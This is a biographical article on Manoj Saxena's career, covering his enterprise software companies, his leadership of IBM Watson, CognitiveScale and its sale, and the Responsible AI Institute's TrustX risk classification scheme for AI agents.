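# Manoj Saxena's career, from enterprise software to IBM Watson and responsible AI

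## Two software companies and IBM Watson, 1998 to 2014

Manoj Saxena is an Indian-born entrepreneur in Austin, Texas. He founded and sold two companies that made enterprise software, the programs organisations buy to run internal work such as claims processing or purchasing. He then ran the business IBM built around Watson, the computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Since leaving IBM he has been an investor and founder, and much of his work concerns responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI so that it is safe, fair, accountable and open to inspection.

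| Year | Step |
|--|--|
| 1998 | Leaves the manufacturer 3M and founds Exterprise |
| 2001 | Sells Exterprise to Commerce One |
| 2002 | Founds Webify |
| 2006 | Sells Webify to IBM and joins IBM |
| 2011 | Becomes general manager of IBM's Watson business |
| 2014 | Leaves IBM for The Entrepreneurs' Fund, a venture capital firm; later chairs the AI company CognitiveScale |
| 2017 | Founds the Responsible AI Institute |
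| 2022 | Founds Trustwise, which works on steering language models inside companies |

The last two dates come from his profile in a staff directory, The Org's *Manoj Saxena*.

Saxena studied at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani and moved to the United States in 1988 for an MBA at Michigan State University, according to The Org and Business Insider India's *This tech VC overcame a crippling fear of failure* (2019). He then spent eight years at 3M, where a training programme on innovation methods got him "hooked", he told Shah in *Five Questions For … Manoj Saxena, AI Investor & Ex-IBM Watson Chief* (2017).

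### Exterprise

Saxena told Shah that he raised his first money on 13 credit cards, with about $200,000 of credit in all, and gave up a $140,000 salary. Exterprise opened in Austin in June 1998.

Exterprise made software for e-marketplaces, websites where many companies buy from and sell to one another. In a simple e-marketplace, a buyer searches a catalogue and compares prices. Exterprise focused on telecommunications, construction and business services, where price plays only a small part in the choice and buyers also care about capacity, service levels, warranty, credit terms and the area a supplier covers. According to Exterprise's *Company Overview*, its product, ActiveMarket, matched a buyer's needs with sellers' capabilities and then took both sides through negotiation and support. It included more than 40 ready-made processes, so a firm opening a marketplace did not have to program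 every step itself.

The overview evidently dates from the first half of 2000, when Exterprise was closing a third funding round of $20 million, half of it already committed by insiders. The company had raised $1 million in March 1999 and $8 million that September. It had about 135 employees, and its customers included Dell, Sprint and 3M, Saxena's former employer. Saxena later told Business Insider India that the staff grew to more than 340 in three years. That growth is possible for a company with so much new funding in 2000, but the figure comes from Saxena himself.

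In March 2001 Commerce One, a Californian company that sold software for public marketplaces, agreed to buy Exterprise. Accounts of the price differ, mostly because Commerce One paid in its own shares while their price was falling. At the announcement it expected to pay no more than 7.5 million shares, worth up to $78 million at the March 19 closing price, or $10.40 a share, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Big Get Bigger* (2001). Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Desperately Seeking Collaboration* (2001) reported that when the deal closed in late May, the total was about 7.22 million shares worth about $59.6 million, or roughly $8.25 a share.

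The May figure better measures what Exterprise's owners received, though they received it as stock. By mid-June the stock was at a little over $4.10, which made the same shares worth about $30 million. Two much higher figures do not fit the terms that Commerce One published. Saxena told Business Insider India that the sale valued the company at $114 million, and *Webifying the Enterprise* (Kachapeswaran, 2005) put it at approximately $100 million.

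Commerce One made the purchase at the end of a boom. Its revenue rose almost 1,100 percent in 2000, to $401 million, and its software ran 157 public marketplaces, according to eWeek's *#2 Commerce One* (2001). Its customers then turned from public marketplaces to private exchanges with their own suppliers. In the first quarter of 2001 the company lost $228 million, most of it in one-time costs, and laid off about a tenth of its staff. It filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2004.

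### Webify and service-oriented architecture

Saxena started another company, Webify, in 2002, with insurers and healthcare companies as its customers. Webify worked on a problem created by the many programs an insurer had accumulated over forty years, each tied to the others by custom connections. An agent who wanted to know whether a customer's claim had gone through, for example, would telephone or e-mail someone to look it up in one of those programs.

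Service-oriented architecture (SOA) is a way of building business software from reusable services that separate systems can call. The insurer keeps its old claims program and puts a standard interface in front of it, creating a "claim status" service. The agent can call that service from a browser or from the agency's own system, and the insurer's call centre can use it too. If the insurer replaces the claims program, none of these callers needs to change, provided the new program accepts the same request and returns the same kind of answer. Webify sold tools for assembling and governing such services. It also sold ready-made services for policy and claims handling in insurance, and for eligibility checks and claims attachments in healthcare.

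Kachapeswaran reported that by August 2005 Webify had 104 employees, $18 million from investors including Trident Capital and Bear Stearns, and customers including Anthem, Fireman's Fund and Prudential. Saxena promised customers a working system within 90 days and told them not to pay if it failed. He said that Webify and IBM had together won more than $100 million of business in twelve months. He didn't say how much of that went to Webify, which is unlikely to have received most of it given its size.

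IBM bought Webify, its partner, on August 2, 2006, for an undisclosed price. About 70 people in Austin and 50 in Mumbai moved to IBM, according to *IBM Acquires Webify and MRO to Enhance Software, Services Offerings* (Roberts, 2006). The analyst Amy Wohl told Computerwoche, a German trade paper, that the deal was no surprise and gave IBM a proven product line that it could plug into WebSphere, its family of programs for connecting a company's applications. Saxena told Roberts that he sold because he expected a large SOA market within three or four years, and IBM could reach it worldwide. At IBM, he at first continued to manage Webify and took on part of IBM's SOA strategy. He reported to Robert LeBlanc, the head of WebSphere, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *IBM Acquires Webify* (2006).

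### From quiz machine to product

Watson beat the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in February 2011. Lohr (2021) writes in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson?* that customers demanded their own Watson, but IBM had little to sell them.

IBM had a room-size machine built for one game. It stored reference works, Wikipedia entries and electronic books. According to Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022), its software, DeepQA, generated a wide range of possible answers for each clue. It then scored every candidate against evidence in the stored texts, and the machine buzzed only if the best score was high enough. David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the project, warned colleagues that the machine was not an all-purpose answer box and might fail a second-grade reading comprehension test. They listened politely, but his warning "wasn't the marketing message," he told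 Lohr.

A hospital or an insurer needed something rather different. The input was now a patient's file, many pages long, where the quiz had supplied a sentence or two. The relevant texts were medical journals or a company's own rules, and many people had to use the system at once. IBM's *AAAI Talk on Cognitive Computing* (2013) has the engineering side of the change:

| | *Jeopardy!* machine | Commercial version, 2013 |
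|--|--|--|
| Hardware | 2,880 processor cores | One Power 750 server |
| Users | One | Thousands |
| Input | Two or three sentences | 20 pages |
| Time to retrain | More than five days | Less than a day |
| Texts | Wikipedia | Medical literature |

People also had to train Watson by hand for each new field, which turned out to be harder than the hardware work. At the health insurer WellPoint, nurses spent more than 14,700 hours training it for utilization management, the insurer's check on whether to approve a treatment in advance. They worked through 25,000 test cases and 1,500 real ones, according to *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, a February 2013 release from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The New York cancer hospital also trained Watson on lung cancer, starting from 1,500 cases.

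### General manager of Watson

Saxena held the post from 2011 until early 2014. A trade report, Burger's *Saxena Leaves IBM, Watson Not Talking* (2014), seems to contradict this by saying that IBM had named him general manager "last November", which would be November 2013. But it also says he had been in the job "for nearly three years", which fits a 2011 start. He was already speaking as general manager of Watson Solutions in September 2011, in Insurance-Canada.ca's *WellPoint and IBM Announce Agreement to Put Watson to Work* (2011). The biography in Insight Partners' *The Future of AI is Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2017) wrongly dates the Watson job from 2006, the year he joined IBM, though the accompanying article says he took over in 2011. The exact day of his appointment is uncertain, but it was no later than September 2011.

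WellPoint was the first large customer to sign. It sold many of its health plans under the Anthem name, which had been on the customer list of Webify, Saxena's earlier company. In March 2012 Citigroup agreed to explore Watson for banking. In a post included in HPCwire's *Watson Gets a Shot at the Banking Business* (2012), Saxena proposed feeding the system customers' profiles and banking activity, along with analyst reports, regulations, news and Twitter, for "a 360-degree view of a customer". According to domain-b's *‘Watson’ to help IBM, Citi offer solutions for finance industry* (2012), IBM would offer this over the internet for a share of the revenue and savings, and it expected Watson to help bring in billions in new revenue by 2015.

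The first commercial products came in February 2013. Interactive Care Insights for Oncology, which initially covered lung cancer, used a patient's medical information to suggest treatment options and recorded the evidence behind each. WellPoint's Interactive Care Reviewer compared a doctor's treatment request with the insurer's policies and clinical guidelines and drafted a response for staff to check. The Watson Engagement Advisor followed in May 2013. It answered customers' questions directly or helped call-centre agents do so, and had about a dozen early users, including USAA, Nielsen and Telstra, according to destinationCRM's *IBM Grooms Watson for Customer Service*. IBM opened Watson's programming tools to outside developers that November.

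Watson had brought in less than $100 million in total by October 2013. The Wall Street Journal obtained the transcript of an internal IBM call from that month and reported on it in *IBM Struggles to Turn Watson Computer Into Big Business* (2014). The executive in charge of Watson, presumably Saxena, had a business plan that would bring in $1 billion a year by 2018, and Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, then set a goal of $10 billion a year within ten years. Saxena said that one of the first big projects, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, had been "in a ditch" early in the year.

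IBM's pricing plan may explain part of the shortfall. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critical commentary on the project, reports that MD Anderson's contract required the centre to pay IBM about a third of the value it derived from the system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, once the system was in full operation. Under terms like these, and Citigroup's, IBM would receive large sums only when a pilot became a working service. In early 2014 the MD Anderson deal was Watson's biggest, at close to $15 million, and IBM executives hoped it would grow to $100 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *IBM's Watson slow to convert knowledge into dollars and cents*.

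The oncology system was also far from working as advertised. Sloan Kettering researchers had reported in 2013 that Watson found all the key data in a patient's records less than half the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014). Doctors' notes are full of jargon and abbreviations, and the hospital's staff spent much of their time coding cases manually so that the system could use them. When the data was tidy, Watson recommended the correct treatments, but these were the ones in the published guidelines, and Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist at the hospital, pointed out that nobody needed Watson for that. Steven D'Amato, director of the Maine Center for Cancer Medicine, called Watson "still a medical student" eleven months after the February 2013 announcement that named the center as one of the first two adopters.

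IBM responded in January 2014 by announcing a $1 billion investment and a new Watson Group of 2,000 people, four or five times the existing number, that would report directly to Rometty. Saxena's biography at Insight Partners credits him with helping to form the group, but Michael Rhodin, a senior vice president, ran it. On February 20, Lev-Ram (2014) broke the news in *IBM Watson chief departs to join Silicon Valley venture fund* that Saxena had left for The Entrepreneurs' Fund, where he would back companies building on Watson. He remained an adviser to Rhodin. The reports give only his own reason for leaving, that he wanted to seed start-ups in the field.

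### What became of the projects

The MD Anderson project continued for two and a half years after Saxena left IBM. IBM and the cancer centre signed the contract in June 2012 and extended it 12 times, according to the trade magazine CIO, which drew on an audit by the University of Texas. The system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to read patient records and medical literature and advise doctors on treatment. The project began with a single group of leukaemia patients and then added five more types of leukaemia. This expansion came eight months after the start according to CIO's report, or about eighteen months according to Dinsmore's, and Saxena was still at IBM on either date. The project added lung cancer roughly two years later, after he had left.

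In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system, and nobody adapted the Advisor to the new one. IBM ended its support that September. The system had never entered clinical use, and the agreement then in force prohibited its use in treating patients. The bill had reached $62 million, with almost $40 million going to IBM and most of the rest to the consultants PwC. The deal in early 2014 was for $15 million, so well over half of IBM's share came from commitments made after Saxena left.

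The audit is weaker evidence about the technology than many retellings suggest, because the auditors examined purchasing and contracts and expressly declined to judge whether the system worked. IBM made the same point in its reply, which appears in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. It also cited 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer decision support, but the pilot system did not reach a clinic. Lohr also reported that Watson struggled with doctors' notes and patient histories at MD Anderson, the same fault that the Sloan Kettering researchers had measured in 2013.

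IBM created Watson Health as a separate business in 2015, after Saxena's time there, and spent more than $4 billion buying companies that held medical and billing data. It shelved Watson for Oncology, the product of the Sloan Kettering partnership, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's assets to the private equity firm Francisco Partners. Quartz's *Where did IBM go wrong with Watson Health* described the deal as selling Watson "for parts". Saxena had no hand in the acquisitions or the sale. IBM's early focus on cancer does date from his time, though by Lohr's account it was Rometty who steered the company towards health care, which she called "our moon shot".

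Watson's more modest customer-service work lasted better. By 2021 IBM counted 40,000 Watson customers. One of its popular products, Watson Assistant, handled routine customer enquiries, much as the Engagement Advisor was meant to do in 2013, and Anthem was among its users. Around 2011, according to Burger, Saxena predicted that commercial acceptance could take ten years, and for customer service he was about right.

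In 2021, Saxena told Lohr that IBM's aim of doing pioneering work for the good of society had been worthy but unrealistic, and that the problems had proved "far more difficult and time-consuming than anticipated". IBM was by then an investor in CognitiveScale, so he was not a detached witness, and his remark does not specify who should have anticipated which difficulties. Ferrucci had given his warning in 2011. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr that he had urged narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but was told he "didn't understand".

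By 2017, Saxena had come to a view similar to Kohn's, at least in the advice he gave others. "People confuse press releases with product," he said in the keynote that Insight Partners summarised. He told businesses to start with small AI projects, avoid large long-term commitments and look for results within 90 days, the same period he had promised Webify's customers in 2005.

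## CognitiveScale, investing and public posts in Texas, 2014 to 2022

On leaving IBM in 2014, Saxena became a managing director of The Entrepreneurs' Fund, a firm in San Mateo, California, that mostly backed young software companies. He joined the existing firm and was founding managing director of its fourth fund, though some later reports say he started the firm itself. Dataversity's *Manoj Saxena, Executive Chairman, CognitiveScale* describes the fourth fund as a $100 million seed fund, which is a fund that invests in companies when they are just starting. It invested only in cognitive computing, IBM's name for systems that read text, weigh evidence and learn from use.

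### Investing alongside IBM

IBM had just set aside $100 million of its own for start-ups that used Watson. This money was separate from Saxena's fund, but he and IBM planned to invest in many of the same companies. According to Lev-Ram, both would begin with health care, retail, travel, financial services and law. Saxena told her that his fund had already made three Watson-related investments besides the first joint one, but he wouldn't name them.

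The first joint investment was in Welltok, a Denver company that ran wellness programmes for employers and health plans. It was building an app, CaféWell Concierge, that would use Watson to learn a person's interests, activities and health and then make specific suggestions. The app might suggest a nearby restaurant with healthy meals or a place to exercise to a traveller, according to Xconomy's *Welltok Raises $25M More, Takes Aim at $2.7T Healthcare Industry* (2014).

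It is unclear how much Saxena's fund put into Welltok, or when. Welltok (2014) announced a $22.1 million round on February 12, eight days before the news that he was leaving IBM. *IBM's Watson Fund invests in health social network Welltok* (Dolan) lists seven investors in that round, including IBM but not The Entrepreneurs' Fund. The fund may have invested separately, or too little to be listed. Saxena would have known the company because IBM picked it as one of the first outside users of Watson in November 2013, when he still ran the Watson business.

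As an adviser to IBM, Saxena worked on starting its $100 million fund and making "side-by-side investments" with his own fund, according to a biography published by Manthan. He was still an adviser in January 2015, according to the Dallas Fed (2015), a regional central bank where he sat on one of the boards.

This position was valuable to Saxena as an investor because he could learn early which start-ups interested IBM and offer the companies he backed a route to IBM's technology and money. IBM also stood to gain, because it needed outside developers to find uses for Watson.

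The travel website WayBlazer shows how closely these roles could overlap. Saxena founded it with Terry Jones, the founder of Travelocity. It was one of the first customers of CognitiveScale, a software company that Saxena chaired and his fund had financed. CognitiveScale's software matched places and offers to a traveller's preferences, while Watson handled ordinary language (BigDATAwire, 2014). IBM invested in WayBlazer in May 2015 (Taft, 2015, *IBM Invests in WayBlazer, Sellpoints to Advance Watson Ecosystem*). Saxena was a founder of the start-up, chairman of its supplier and, at least until that January, an adviser to its new investor. He did not hide these ties, and it is unclear whether he had a say in IBM's decision. Still, they make IBM's investment weak evidence that an independent investor had judged the business sound.

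Saxena also chaired SparkCognition, another Austin company, which used AI to analyse security and safety problems. The Dallas Fed listed him as the company's chairman in February 2016 and January 2017.

### Who founded CognitiveScale

CognitiveScale, originally spelled "Cognitive Scale", came out of secrecy in Austin in October 2014 after 18 months of development. Several accounts call Saxena its founder, including FinSMEs' *CognitiveScale Closes $21.8M Series B Financing*, which says he founded it in 2013.

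The better evidence suggests that Matt Sanchez, who had led IBM's Watson Labs, founded CognitiveScale. Taft (2014), in *Ex-IBMers Launch Watson-Based Cognitive Scale*, named Sanchez as founder and chief technology officer, Saxena as chairman, and The Entrepreneurs' Fund as the backer. The company's own funding announcement, CognitiveScale (2016), also lists Sanchez as founder. The dates fit Sanchez better too, because eighteen months before the launch was about April 2013, when Saxena was still running Watson at IBM.

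The term "co-founder" became more common later. O'Halloran (2018), in *As AI evolves, CognitiveScale is doubling down on practicality*, used it for Akshay Sabhikhi, the chief executive, who had also come from IBM. Saxena was the company's first financier and its chairman. By August 2016 he was executive chairman, a title that usually means the holder helps run the business.

It had about 50 staff at the launch, some of them in India. Sanchez told CRN's *Former IBM Execs Think Up Smart Cloud Platform* that revenue for 2014 would reach "multimillion dollars" but declined to give a figure. Larger investors came in two years later:

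| Date | Money raised | Investors named |
|--|--|--|
| By October 2014 | Undisclosed seed money | The Entrepreneurs' Fund |
| August 2016 | $21.8 million | Norwest Venture Partners, Intel Capital |
| Later addition to the 2016 round | Round reaches $25 million | Microsoft Ventures |
| June 2017 | $15 million | USAA, The Westly Group and the three above |

The company's total funding passed $50 million in June 2017, according to CognitiveScale (2017), which leaves roughly $10 million for the seed money and any other funding before August 2016. IBM was also an investor, and the health insurer Anthem had become one by 2022. Anthem and USAA had both been Watson customers while Saxena was at IBM.

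### What the software did

CognitiveScale started from what it called "dark data", meaning e-mails, reviews, images, notes and other material that a company stores but its ordinary programs can't read. Sanchez said 80 percent of data was dark. By 2016 the company sold two main products. ENGAGE dealt with a client's customers, for instance through a website or an app, and AMPLIFY helped the client's staff.

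The best documented customer is USAA, a financial group in San Antonio that sells banking and insurance to military families. In June 2017 it agreed to use the software for its more than 12 million members and for the advisers who serve them. Reports of the deal by VentureBeat's *Intel and Microsoft join $15 million investment into CognitiveScale* and American Banker's *USAA invests in cognitive technology company*, together with the company's own descriptions, give the main steps:

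1. The software collects data from different departments and from outside the company. Some of it sits in neat tables, like account balances, and some is free text.
2. It builds up a picture of each member from what the person has declared, what the software has observed and what it can infer. Suppose a member tells an adviser that she is changing jobs, and then looks up mortgage rates three times. The new job is declared and the searches are observed. That she plans to move house is an inference, and may be wrong.
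3. It suggests something to the member or to the adviser, along with the evidence for it. In this example that might be a home insurance quote.
4. It records what the member does with the suggestion and adjusts later ones.

USAA was to follow what CognitiveScale called its 10-10-10 model. According to Finextra's *USAA takes stake in cognitive computing firm*, a client would choose and model its first system in 10 hours, set it up with its own data in 10 days and have it in use within 10 weeks. In 2014, CognitiveScale had used the same slogan for a faster schedule, offering a "cognitive cloud" in 10 seconds, an app in 10 hours and a version fitted to the client's data in 10 days. Ten weeks is more believable for a bank, but the 2017 reports describe a plan made by a customer that was also buying a stake, so they are not evidence of how well the software worked.

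Evidence of results is thin for other customers too. *CognitiveScale B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* lists 15 cases, but outsiders can't check them because the clients appear only under labels such as "Large Health Insurer" and "Global 500 Bank". In these accounts, the health insurer cut its call-centre costs, the bank got a research assistant for its analysts, and a hospital group used the software to reduce its losses from unpaid bills.

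One of the company's case studies, *Large Insurers Company achieves hyper-personalized underwriting and improved price-to-risk correlation*, concerns an insurer that wanted its prices to match risk more closely. CognitiveScale combined account data with past transactions, enquiries and other sources into a "Profile-of-One" for each current and prospective customer. The insurer used these profiles from the first sales contact through policy management.

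An insurer that sets prices this way needs to know why its model quotes one person more than another, and whether it treats some groups unfairly. CognitiveScale sold a tool called Certifai that checked a finished model from outside, by feeding it cases and looking at its decisions. To explain why a loan was refused, Certifai searched for the smallest change to the application that would get it approved, such as $4,000 more in yearly income. Repeating this search over many applicants could also point to bias, for example if women generally needed larger changes than men. Such a gap doesn't prove that a model is unfair, since the groups may differ in ways that affect repayment, but it shows the bank where to look. Saxena also worked on this subject outside the company through AI Global, the non-profit that became the Responsible AI Institute.

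### The sale to Tecnotree

Tecnotree, a Finnish company that makes billing and customer-management software for telephone operators, bought CognitiveScale's business. Tecnotree announced the deal on December 9, 2022 and closed it the next day, so reports that date the sale to 2023 are wrong.

CognitiveScale presented the deal as an "acquisition by Tecnotree" and an exciting extension of its mission, but Tecnotree's stock-exchange notice, *Inside information* (2022), calls it a "limited-asset purchase". Tecnotree bought the intellectual property, including 108 granted patents, Certifai and the main Cortex platform. It paid $600,000 in cash and took over $5.4 million of debt, including interest, that CognitiveScale had secured against its patents and other intellectual property. Tecnotree repeated both figures in its annual report for 2022.

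The total of $6 million was less than an eighth of what investors had put into CognitiveScale, and nine-tenths of it was debt. Unless the company had other assets left to distribute, its shareholders could have received at most $600,000, and other creditors may have had a claim on that. Tecnotree expected the purchase to add $5 million in annual recurring revenue during 2023, so it paid little more than one year's expected sales. It also warned its investors that CognitiveScale's past performance might not indicate what the assets would earn.

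CognitiveScale said in its announcement that the platform served more than 100 million customers. These were the customers of the banks, insurers and other companies that used it, so the number is a poor guide to CognitiveScale's own income.

The company had changed chief executive by then, and Bob Picciano spoke for it in the announcement. TelecomDrive's *Tecnotree Set to Acquire CognitiveScale* quoted Sanchez, still a board member, calling the sale a "natural extension" into telecommunications. Neither man explained the price. The sale was a much poorer result for Saxena than those of Exterprise and Webify, and biographies that describe CognitiveScale only by its investors and patents omit it.

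### The San Antonio branch board

For most of these years, Saxena was a director of the San Antonio branch of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The Dallas bank is one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, and its San Antonio branch has its own board.

The Dallas Fed appointed Saxena to its San Antonio branch board in March 2012, while he was running Watson, for a term that ended on December 31, 2014, according to the bank's *Manoj Saxena appointed to Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' San Antonio Branch* (2012). In January 2015 the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington appointed him to a second term, which ended on December 31, 2017. This made him eligible to chair the branch board, because only directors appointed by the Governors can do so. He became chair pro tem, the deputy, in February 2015 and was chairman in 2016 and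 2017. Directors are usually limited to two full terms, and in February 2018 the Dallas Fed announced that the Governors had appointed the economist Marie Mora to the branch board for a term ending in December 2020.

Branch directors report on their region's economy. Saxena and six others could describe the hiring, prices and investment they saw in south Texas. In the Dallas Fed's 2012 list, the other six included the heads of USAA and the restaurant chain Whataburger. Branch directors' reports help inform the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, but the directors have no vote on it.

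Some biographies confuse this branch board with the board of the Dallas bank itself. Dataversity's, for instance, lists Saxena as chairman of the branch and also as a board member of the "Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas". The Dallas Fed's own announcements place him only on the seven-member branch board. According to the Federal Reserve's *Overview*, a regional bank's board supervises the bank and has nine members. Commercial banks in the district elect six, and the Governors appoint the other three, one of whom they choose as chair.

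### Teaching and civic boards

Saxena has also taught at the University of Texas at Austin, though the dates and courses are hard to establish. In 2012 he sat on the boards of the Austin Technology Council, a trade group, and Any Baby Can, a charity for families with young children. He advised GlobalGiving, a website that raises money for charities, and a centre for venture capital and entrepreneurship at Michigan State University. He later joined the national board of Communities In Schools, which places support workers in public schools.

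## The Responsible AI Institute, from principles to testing AI agents

The Responsible AI Institute is a non-profit based in Austin that helps organisations govern their use of AI. Saxena founded it as AI Global, and it had taken its present name by June 2023.

The Responsible AI Institute was founded in 2016 according to its website, and in 2017 according to The Org. Saxena has used both dates. In *From Policy to Practice*, an essay from early 2025, he wrote that it was founded eight years earlier, in about 2017. On a panel at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco later that year, he said nine years, which means 2016. He also said he was running IBM Watson at the time, according to the transcript in PwC's *How do you govern AI globally?* (2026).

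That can't be right, because he had left IBM by February 20, 2014, almost two years before 2016. By August 2016 he was executive chairman of CognitiveScale, so he evidently started the Institute while leading a company that sold AI to businesses.

In February 2025, Saxena was the Institute's founder and chairman, and Jeff Easley, its general manager, spoke for it when it announced a new strategy. By June 2026, Saxena was executive chairman, which suggests a larger role in running the Institute.

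### From certification to badges

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that it does. According to Partnership on AI, this work requires criteria and methods for judging an AI system, and people with the skill to apply them.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and a standard requires the bank to put a named person in charge of the model and test it for bias every three months. An assessor reads the bank's policies, asks for the test records and interviews the person in charge. If the bank has met these requirements, it conforms to the standard. The model may still be biased, because the standard requires testing but sets no limit on how much bias the tests can find.

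MLCommons (2026), an industry association building its own assurance programme, says this gap exists in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The standard sets procedures but not the measurements that would show whether a model stays within acceptable risk.

The Institute first set out to certify AI systems. Purdue University's partner page, *Responsible AI Institute*, describes the Institute's "conformity assessments and certifications for AI systems" as a service for people who build, sell or buy AI. But in June 2023, six or seven years after its founding, the Institute still called itself a non-profit "building" assessments and a certification programme (Responsible AI Institute, 2023). It is unclear which standards the early scheme used, who carried out the assessments and whether any system was ever certified. The Institute now says on its website that it issues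 "badges, not certifications" and is not a compliance auditor.

In February 2025, after a six-month review, the Responsible AI Institute announced that it would go beyond policy advocacy and offer tools, verification and badges. Its *From Policy to Practice* (2025) pointed out that governments were retreating from AI rules. The United States had revoked its executive order on AI, and the EU had withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive. Meanwhile, companies were rushing to use AI agents, systems that plan and take actions, such as making a payment, as well as producing text. According to the announcement, 51 percent of companies were already using agents and "another 78%" were about to start. These figures add up to 129 percent, so the two groups must overlap.

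In his own explanation, Saxena emphasised agents more. He wrote that organisations were struggling to balance governance with innovation, and that when a system can move money or enter sensitive systems without human oversight, "the margin for error essentially disappears". He called a research paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the roadmap for the new strategy. That paper gives some reason for caution about the badges because, by Saxena's summary, it treats verifying AI systems and evaluating several agents working together as unsolved problems.

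The Institute planned to release six products in stages, starting that March. One would monitor AI systems for risks as they ran, and another would attack them to find weaknesses. Others would help write company policies or check an AI system's carbon footprint and cost. The sixth, also listed as an agent, was access to premium research.

It also promoted badges under the name RAISE Pathways. Blackbaud, which makes software for charities and schools, has earned two, one of them for its generative AI. For the other, the Institute assessed 74 safeguards and procedures, according to Nunes in *Blackbaud Reinforces Its Responsible AI Approach With Independent Certifications*. These came from ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, an engineering standard on ethical design and Google's recommended practices.

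Nunes, who manages AI governance at Blackbaud, writes that the generative AI badge "measures practice rather than intent". "Practice" here means how the company manages AI, from designing systems to handling risks and assigning oversight. Nunes describes no test in which an assessor gave the AI difficult cases and recorded what it did. Nunes also calls the badges "certifications", a word the Institute now avoids.

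### TrustX in health care and finance

The Responsible AI Institute sets out four steps for TrustX, its programme for AI agents. The Institute classifies the risk of a system, decides which controls the system needs, checks for evidence that those controls exist and work, and issues a badge. The company also gets a file of the evidence to show auditors. The Institute tells customers that their regulator "recognizes" the badge, but it doesn't name any regulator that has agreed to do so.

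The first version, TrustX Health, began in England on December 9, 2025. The Institute's partners were the University of Cambridge's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab, the health think tank The King's Fund, and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex. The last is one of 15 regional networks that spread new methods through the National Health Service (NHS). The partners wanted one place where the NHS and social care providers could have agents scored, tested and monitored. Agents that passed would carry a "trusted AI technology" badge that had to be renewed.

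According to the Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025), the first uses would be non-clinical, and early work had begun at the Sussex Partnership trust. Founders of several health technology companies, including TORTUS and Rapid Health, were helping to design the scheme. They know how such products work in clinics, but their companies are also likely candidates for the badge.

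TrustX for Finance followed on June 15, 2026. Samuel Assefa of U.S. Bank chairs its working group on banking and commerce, and Paul Dongha of NatWest chairs the programme, according to the Responsible AI Institute. Participating banks are to test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment, before giving them real work. They will start with payments and purchases.

The launch also extended TrustX beyond agents that a bank builds to agents that it buys from suppliers and ordinary systems that an agent can reach. An agent with a password can read a customer database, for example, even though the bank may never have thought of the database as part of an AI system. The Responsible AI Institute (2026) promised a free public registry of risk rules, controls and model designs for agents, so that outsiders could inspect the working group's results.

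In the announcement, Saxena said that banks can't approve autonomous AI "using governance models built for static systems". Assefa and Dongha agreed that the industry needed classification and controls. Their support shows that two large banks take the problem seriously, though neither Assefa nor Dongha reported that an agent had been through the process.

### How the risk classification works

In July 2026, the Institute published its method for sorting agents by risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a form that a company fills in for each agent. Manoj Saxena is not an author. The Saxena on the paper is Rhea Saxena, the Institute's technical and product lead, according to Blackbaud's *Responsible by Design*.

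The form begins with a checklist of six properties to establish whether the system is an agent. A system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. The answers help the company understand its system but do not affect the risk tier.

The company then picks one of five autonomy levels, named after what is left for the human user to do:

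1. Operator: the user directs every action.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and act together.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations.
5. Observer: the agent acts alone, and the user can only watch.

Each agent then gets twelve scores from 1 to 3. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent, and the table shows two of them: a decision support system, which advises a doctor or banker who makes the final choice, and a transaction agent, which handles purchases, payments or claims.

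| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Decision support | Transaction agent |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Autonomy | Human needed for every action | Human can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | Whole enterprise | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 1 | 1 |
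| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside or cross-domain systems | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | Team or department | Enterprise or public | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or cascading effects | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
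| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Combines or infers across sessions | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External or multi-tool paths | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **17** | **15** |
| **Average** | | | | **1.42** | **1.25** |
| **Tier** | | | | **High** | **Medium** |

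An agent is High risk if any score is 3 or if it works at autonomy level 5. It is Medium if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and Low if every score is 1. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can raise a borderline Low agent to Medium. When several agents work together, the group takes the tier of its riskiest member.

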